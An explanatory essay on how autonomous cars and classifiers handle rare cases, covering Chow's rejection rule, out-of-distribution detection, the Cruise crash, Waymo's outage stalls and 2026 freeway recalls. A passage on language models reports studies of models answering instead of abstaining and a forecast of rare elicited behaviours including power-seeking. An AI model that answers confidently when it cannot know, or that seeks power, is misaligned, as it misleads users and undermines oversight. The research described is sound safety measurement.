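C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs $c$. If the classifier's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering costs $1-p$ on average. Declining is therefore cheaper when $1-p > c$, which is the same as

$$p < 1-c.$$

With $c = 0.2$, the classifier should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. It doesn't need to know exactly how sure it is, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out.

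For a car, $c$ is the harm of a needless stop divided by the harm of a mistake. If a mistake is 10,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1 in 10,000. It then has to distinguish a 99.98% chance of being right, when it should stop, from a 99.995% chance, when it should continue. Engineers would need tens of thousands of similar cases to check such figures. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

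The penalty for declining can also vary with the situation, as it does in the general form of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Stopping on an empty side street does little harm, but stopping in front of an ambulance may lead to a death. In an unfamiliar scene, a car may get this penalty wrong as well as the right action.

### Scoring an unfamiliar input

Chow's $p$ also has a weakness with new kinds of input. A classifier whose only classes are cars, cyclists and pedestrians divides 100% of the probability among those three, even if the camera is pointing at a fallen power line. Engineers therefore add an out-of-distribution detector, which scores each input and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold.

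One simple score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the classifier's own confidence, a method included in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Another is the input's distance from the training examples. The two scores can disagree. The prototypical network described earlier was nearly certain about a recording that resembled neither of its classes, so a detector based on confidence would accept it. A detector based on distance would flag the recording because its squared distance from the nearest prototype was 98, while every training recording was at a squared distance of 1 from the prototype of its own class.

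Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that such misplaced confidence is typical of a common type of neural network. A ReLU is a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input on unchanged. A network of such units is made up of linear pieces. If one starts at the training data and keeps going in one direction, one eventually stays on a single piece, where each class's score changes in a straight line. The gap between the top two scores then almost always keeps growing. With two classes, the confidence is

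$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{gap}}}.$$

If the gap is half the distance travelled, confidence is 62% at a distance of 1, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20.

Images limit this effect because pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on inputs far from the data, which greatly reduced the problem without reducing accuracy. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others as inputs get farther from the training data. These remedies deal with inputs far from all the training data, but many edge cases on the road are close to some of it.

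No detector can work for every possible kind of new input. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several impossibility theorems about learning to detect classes that were absent from training. When new and familiar inputs overlap, a detector that accepts almost all ordinary scenes will miss a new kind of scene that falls among the ones it accepts, and more ordinary data won't help. A guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how new inputs differ from old ones. Fang and colleagues add that some conditions of their theorems may not hold in practice.

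Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached more positive results in several cases by letting the required number of examples vary with the problem. But that number is hard to use before anyone knows what the new input will be.

### Mostly false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if new scenes are rare enough. Suppose 1 scene in 100,000 is new, and the detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary scenes. In ten million scenes, the results would be:

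| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes | 95 | 5 |
| Ordinary scenes | 99,999 | 9,899,901 |

Only 95 of about 100,000 alarms are real, or roughly 1 in 1,000. By Chow's reasoning, stopping at every alarm makes sense only if mishandling a new scene is over 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly. That may be true of a scene where someone could die, but most new scenes are harmless.

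Checking the alarms would also take many people. If each scene lasts ten seconds, a car would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. A fleet of 1,000 cars would raise one every second, and resolving them would keep 30 people constantly busy if each took half a minute.

Requiring two detectors to agree could help a lot. If their errors were independent, they would jointly catch 90% of new scenes and wrongly flag 0.01% of ordinary ones, so about 1 alarm in 12 would be real. But errors are rarely independent, since an odd shadow that sets off one detector may well set off the other. A milder response is often better, because many more false alarms are acceptable if the car only eases off the accelerator than if it stops in its lane.

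### Why a traffic break may not trigger an alarm

A detector measures whether an input is unusual, but safety depends on whether the usual action is wrong. The pedestrian in a dinosaur costume would probably trigger an alarm, although the usual response is correct. A traffic break might not trigger one, because all its parts are common and a single image of it could easily be mistaken for an officer driving to a crash.

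The unusual part is the movement across all the lanes, so a detector that scored several seconds of video would have a better chance of detecting it. Engineers can also train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. But if all the models have learned from similar recordings to move over for a patrol car, they will agree on the wrong action. The Waymo that tried to pass officers on Interstate 280 may have had this problem, though public accounts don't show whether its software detected anything unusual.

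### Language models that answer anyway

As a simple fallback, a language model can reply with "I don't know" or a clarifying question. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models would do this, using *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should not answer outright, such as those with unknown answers, false premises or missing details. For example, "How long is the drive?" is missing a detail if the user named no destination.

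Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller ones. Further training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects that training focused on. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these figures may not describe current ones.

Chow's rule suggests one possible reason. If training rewards a right answer and gives nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, declining scores the same as being wrong. Then $c = 1$, and a model should never decline, however unsure it is. Better reasoning would not fix this, because the problem is in how training scores answers.

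A follow-up, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't. The paper also proposes a method that improves abstention. The Waymo in San Antonio failed in a similar way when it detected flood water but drove on.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian under the car

A car that detects a problem still needs a safe way to respond. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car lost track of her as a pedestrian but detected an obstacle and braked. It still hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, counts the braking among the things that went right, because the car treated an unidentified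 object as a possible person.

The car came to a stop less than two seconds after the impact. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again, to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise (2024) made public a technical analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, which traced the second movement to a chain of errors:

1. The pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could see little more than her raised leg.
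2. The collision software therefore placed her at the side of the car instead of in front of it.
3. For a side impact, the software chose to pull over to the outermost lane. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map made it treat the spot as unacceptable.

The car might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because her body made a wheel slip, and the software reacted to the slip without recognising that a person had caused it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

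Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the crash an "edge case", but more pictures of pedestrians probably would not have prevented the dragging. The collision software responded to every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian, so its response changed because it got the woman's position wrong, not because it failed to classify her.

The industry calls a stable stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman objects to the term because the risk need not be minimal. Moving out of traffic is usually safer than blocking a lane, but not when a person is under the car. Remote staff connected to the Cruise car within about five seconds of the impact and saw it already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them. He suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. Krisher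 (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped in similar cases.

A fallback has edge cases of its own. It depends on the same sensors, maps and judgements as ordinary driving, and the car uses it when those are most likely to be wrong.

### The San Francisco power cut

Staying put and waiting for a person has the opposite weakness. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, under a protocol that Waymo had adopted as a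 precaution when its fleet was smaller.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates how often the confirmation protocol failed. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

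A few stops seriously disrupted emergency work. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stalled Waymo blocked it. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Reports of trouble peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets. The agency acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

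Remote assistance works well when cars need it at different times. Suppose each of 829 cars needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others. About eight will need it at any moment, and 20 operators will almost always be enough. If a power cut raises the share to 10%, about 83 cars will need help at once, four times as many as those operators can handle. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car.

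Waiting cars can make the problem worse by holding up others. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on the internet and society, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if staff deal with each car separately. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also hit mobile networks. An event that makes cars need help can therefore also prevent them from getting it.

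Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Better recognition of dark traffic lights would have done little for a car that had already recognised them and was waiting for permission to cross. Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden surges in requests. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo director explained that the company can also tell its cars when a region has lost power, so that they can cross dark junctions without asking.

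That change reduces the load on staff by removing a human check, and is designed for a kind of emergency Waymo has now faced. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). After an earthquake, a car at a dark junction might also have to notice that the road ahead has cracked, while thousands of other cars need help and the phone network is down.

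## How much testing shows that rare cases are handled, and what the road record shows

If regulators demand proof that a robotaxi can handle rare events, one possible form of proof is a long record of driving without a failure. Elementary probability gives how long the record must be to support a given claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet fails at random, at a rate of $\lambda$ failures per mile. The chance that it drives $m$ miles without failing is $e^{-\lambda m}$. If it has in fact driven $m$ miles without failing, an engineer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting $e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$ gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

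$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a car that has made 10,000 left turns without a mistake probably makes fewer than 3 mistakes per 10,000 turns, but its rate could still be 2 per 10,000.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to road deaths. About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars running day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If one person died along the way, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing.

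Showing that the cars are better than people takes far longer, because it requires comparing two rates instead of ruling out a high one. A count of $k$ deaths varies by chance by about $\sqrt{k}$, so estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, those would take 8.8 billion miles to occur. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries, which are about 70 times as common. All of these figures are for 95% confidence:

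| What the miles should show | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The last row gives the distance at which cars that really are 20% better would have an 80% chance of passing the test, since they could still fail by bad luck.

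Robotaxi fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about two and a half years, but 11 billion would take over a century.

For one kind of situation, the rule applies to encounters instead of miles. To show that its cars mishandle fewer than 1% of traffic breaks, a fleet must handle about 300 of them without a mistake. If it met one every twenty weeks, as in the earlier example, it would need 115 years. A fleet that passed 50 closed freeway lanes a day would pass 300 in six days.

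### What a clean record predicts

In 1993, software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described a harsher limit on testing for requirements such as one failure per billion hours in critical aircraft software. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test a single system for that long, and testing many copies at once would still take a long time.

Their argument concerns what a clean record allows one to expect. Suppose that before the test, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability density of the rate $\lambda$ is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The chance of a further $t$ hours without a failure is then

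$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000 hours and a 95% chance of getting through the next 53. A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as a very simple design or a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support a claim as strong as one failure in a billion hours.

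These calculations assume that neither the software nor the conditions change. Waymo updates its cars' software regularly, so strictly speaking each update starts a new record. A car will probably still do well at most of what it did well before an update, but the miles driven before the update did not test that assumption. The school-bus failures described below began with an update.

Developers usually improve a car by driving it until something surprising happens, fixing that, and driving on. Koopman argued in a 2018 paper that this works badly if the surprises have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very rare kinds together make up much of the total.

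Suppose, as an invented example, that surprises fall into six groups, and each group as a whole produces one surprise per million miles. Each kind of surprise in the first group occurs once per 10 million miles, each kind in the second once per 100 million, and so on up to once per trillion in the sixth. Suppose also that engineers fix every kind perfectly the first time it occurs. The fleet meets a surprise every 167,000 miles at the start, every 307,000 after a billion miles, and every 442,000 after ten billion. The last nine billion miles reduce the rate by less than a third. In the earlier example, where every kind was equally rare, going from one billion miles to five billion reduced the rate of new surprises by a factor of more than fifty.

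A company could get some idea of which example is closer to real roads by checking in its log how fast the missing mass falls as the miles add up.

### Forecasting rare answers from a language model

Developers of language models have a similar problem, since a model may answer a few thousand test queries safely and then give a dangerous answer to one of the billions it receives in use. But unlike a crash count, a language model lets developers estimate, for any query, the probability of a particular kind of answer, even if the model hasn't given one yet.

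Erik Jones and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, used these probabilities to forecast rare behaviours in 2025. They called the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. Most queries have a tiny $p$, but the largest $p$ in a sample tends to grow as the sample does. They converted each probability into a score,

$$s = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and found that among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They fitted the line to a small sample and extended it to larger ones. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

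Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one in a hundred has $p = 10^{-6}$ and the worst one in a thousand has $p = 10^{-4}$. Then a tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces $-\ln p$ from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Extending the line to a million queries divides $-\ln p$ by 1.5 three more times, to 2.7. The worst query in a million is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about 6.5% of the time, although the worst query in the test produced it only one time in ten thousand.

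Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, over up to a thousand times as many queries as they had used to fit the forecasts. Most forecasts of the risk from the worst query were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is too imprecise to guarantee safety, but accurate enough to warn a developer that a behaviour absent from testing is likely to appear in use.

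The method assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and someone has to specify the behaviour in advance. It also needs a graded measure of how close the system came to failing. In driving, near misses could provide this measure when the danger is a collision. They would help less with a car that drives smoothly down a closed lane, because its motion may not look like a near miss.

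### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence on Waymo's safety is about injuries, as expected from the number of miles each claim needs. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The estimate for serious injuries had a wide margin of error because it depended on a handful of crashes.

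Waymo has since published higher figures based on more miles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that, as of November 2026, the company claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Waymo produces these numbers itself, but outsiders have checked some of the underlying data. NPR noted that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles fell over time.

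There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo's fleet had driven at least 200 million miles by April 2026, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. RAND's fatality rate for human drivers implies about 2.2 deaths over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have an 11% chance of having none. Koopman told the magazine that Waymo would need to drive a billion miles before anyone knew how its fatality rate compared with that of human drivers. At the human rate, a billion miles would bring about 11 deaths, so five or fewer would be good evidence that the cars are less deadly.

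The comparison has other limits. Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing from the benchmark. The New Republic adds that most of Waymo's miles come from places with relatively good driving conditions, such as Phoenix and the Bay Area. The peer-reviewed study covered surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways.

A low average can also hide repeated failure in one kind of situation, as with the guarantee about average error discussed earlier. The crash comparison counts injuries, so even if every Waymo entered every closed lane it came to, the result would not change until somebody got hurt.

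### Closed freeway lanes

The two federal filings on the June 2026 recall give dates for a series of such failures. On April 11, a Waymo drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a freeway in Phoenix, and five more cases occurred on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to improve how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction, according to the filing that NHTSA received on June 17.

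Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News about an incident in May. He said there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up. It eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood, with police following.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those it had equipped to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. An amended filing of July 2, also published by NHTSA, describes a broad remedy:

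- The software became better at recognising freeway construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards.
- Cars now slowed down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to give remote staff more ability to help a car that entered one.

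All the driverless cars had the new software by June 29. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, according to the filing. The return seems to have been gradual, since Holt (2026) reported on July 29, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, that it was beginning.

The remedy did not stop the closed-lane incidents. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the next recall filing that Waymo's cars had eight more between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* adds that the last three came three days after Waymo had tried to reduce this risk by adjusting where its cars could drive.

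On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. In a statement six days later, it said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. CBS News reports that the DMV cited two incidents: the traffic break on Interstate 280 and a case in which three Waymos entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The date of the Burlingame case is uncertain. Potter gives November 5, but the three cars' entries could also be the three incidents that the recall filing dates to November 9.

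Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the United States. On November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, over closed lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* quotes the company as blaming "unusual circumstances" for the incidents. As of November 30, according to Rivers, Waymo was still working on a remedy and keeping its cars off freeways.

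### An officer hidden by traffic

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, about intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. The fullest account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from AutoSpies, a minor car website. On May 8, 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer.

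This car recognised a hand signal and obeyed it, but apparently had no way to keep treating the order as valid while the officer was out of sight. More pictures of officers with raised hands would not have fixed that. Engineers would need either recordings long enough to include the interruption or an explicit rule that an order stands until someone cancels it. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on November 6.

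### School buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NPR reported that a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one in September 2025, and that the school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 such cases, including one in which a student was still in the road.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. It caused no trouble of this kind until a software release on August 20, 2025, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

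Mawakana had called the Atlanta case an edge case. According to the filing, the cars handled school buses before the release and failed when an improvement to one part of the system changed how another part behaved. On that account, a shortage of school buses in the data had little to do with the failure. A test on school buses before August, however long, would not have revealed the problem.

Waymo sent out a correction between November 5 and November 17, 2025. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported that Austin's schools issued a twentieth citation after the company said it had fixed the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened afterward, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates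 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency, is also investigating.

Waymo told Reuters that it had further improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Its filing lists 12 citations in about seven weeks of autumn 2025, so eight months without one suggests real progress, even allowing for the summer holidays. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it, and the federal query was still open in November.

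### Rare for a driver, common for a fleet

At half a million trips a week, Waymo's fleet made roughly 2.9 million trips in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. It had eleven closed-lane incidents in that time, or about one per 260,000 trips. A person who made two trips a day and had the same error rate would enter a closed lane about once every 350 years.

But most of those trips never went near a closed freeway lane. The failure rate per closure must have been much higher, perhaps thousands of times higher, and no public document gives the number of closures the cars handled correctly. NHTSA reasoned similarly about school buses in 2025. Given the number of miles Waymo drove each week, the agency thought earlier incidents like the one shown on television were very likely.

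A shortage of examples therefore explains little about these failures. A fleet that meets closures often enough to fail at eleven in 40 days also records plenty of examples, including closures it handles well. Waymo had detailed records of 13 failures from the spring, knew what the cars should have done in each, and made several changes in response. If the main obstacle were that dangerous situations supply few examples (premise 2), closed lanes should have been among the easier problems to solve.

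The fix may have failed for several reasons. The autumn closures may have differed from the spring ones in ways that mattered to the software, as Waymo's reference to unusual circumstances implies. In that case, coupling was weak, and what the cars learned from one closure carried over poorly to the next. Or the fix may have worked on most closures, but the cars met more of them because Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September. A later update may also have undone part of the improvement, as happened with school buses. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct. The first would support the view that the model needs many examples of each variety of closure, but the last has more to do with how engineers test new releases.

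Koopman favours something like the first. He told The Verge, as relayed by Clubic, that Waymo had begun to mishandle subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since it moved to end-to-end AI, which can fail when a familiar object appears in an unusual setting. This fits the May incidents well, because a gap between two cones looks like an opening but the car should stay out of it. Koopman is an outsider, though, and Waymo has neither confirmed nor rejected his diagnosis in its filings.

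In June, Waymo also blamed the priority its cars gave to avoiding other hazards. The school-bus filing describes the same type of error in more detail. Each time, the car had two individually sensible aims, such as staying stopped for a bus and not blocking it, and acted on the wrong one. Testing each aim separately would not reveal the error.

Data still matters, because a system that learns from examples may also learn how to balance its aims, and the useful examples would be those where the aims conflict. These are rarer than examples of closures or school buses in general. A system with 100 such aims has 4,950 pairs of them, and a software change could upset the balance in any pair. Where engineers set the balance by hand, as the school-bus filing suggests they did at least in part, they can correct it without more examples, but they still have to find which pairs conflict.

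A faster car has less room to recover from such errors. Clubic reports that Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's other co-chief executive, has described freeway driving as very easy to learn but very hard to master. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, said the delay in reaching remote staff becomes a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed covers 31 metres a second, so it would travel more than 300 metres if a remote operator took ten seconds to answer. The extra remote assistance in the June remedy could help a car leave a construction zone, but could rarely keep it from entering one at full speed.

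### Fewer injuries, or competence in ordinary cases

Waymo responded to the California order by saying that the closures on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. According to the recall filing, the same was true of all eleven autumn incidents. By the rule of three, though, eleven incidents without a collision are weak evidence that the risk is low. If each had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been a 5% chance of none in eleven. The true risk is probably much lower because the cars can avoid people and vehicles, but eleven incidents are too few to show that.

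The order could increase total injuries, because passengers who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may ride with a human driver instead. On surface streets, human drivers hurt far more people per mile than Waymo does, but it is uncertain whether that is also true on freeways. Waymo had offered public freeway rides for about a year, with an interruption of at least five weeks, and has not published a freeway comparison as strong as the one for city streets.

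The DMV applied a different standard, that a car should not make mistakes almost any licensed driver would avoid. Hawkins thought human drivers would usually have had no trouble with these situations. Hogan doubted the Waymo on Interstate 280 would have hit anyone, because the cars are good at avoiding collisions, but he thought regulators would not accept even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi.

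One argument for this standard is that robotaxis may reduce total injuries by protecting passengers and pedestrians, yet bring a new danger to road workers, who work a few feet from fast traffic and rely on drivers to respect the cones. Another is that the cars in a fleet repeat the same errors. When one person misreads a gap in the cones, the next driver will usually read it correctly, but seven Waymos made the same mistake on one day.

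The standard also matters because nobody can test a car on kinds of event that have never occurred. Licensing examiners have the same problem with people, so they infer that a learner who handles ordinary junctions sensibly will probably handle strange ones sensibly too. If the same inference works for machines, a car that drives into a marked construction zone gives reason to doubt how it would behave after an earthquake, whatever its injury record. But it may not work, because Waymo's cars avoid many crashes that people cause through inattention or speed, yet fail at tasks that people find trivial. Their skills evidently don't go together as a person's do, so success or failure at an easy task is weaker evidence of how they would handle a hard one.

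Human drivers also fall short of the standard. They drive past stopped school buses often enough that Waymo's safety board looked at the rates before deciding on the 2025 recall, but the board still went ahead with it.

A company can show that its cars handle a situation identified in advance much sooner than it can show that they lower the death rate. The DMV says it will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, but it has not said publicly how much evidence it wants. To show that its cars enter fewer than one closed lane in a thousand, Waymo would need them to handle about 3,000 varied closures without an error, all with the same software. It could run these tests with specialists at the wheel, which the order still allows. It would probably have to stage most traffic breaks,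 ideally with highway patrol officers who vary the manoeuvre in ways the engineers did not choose.
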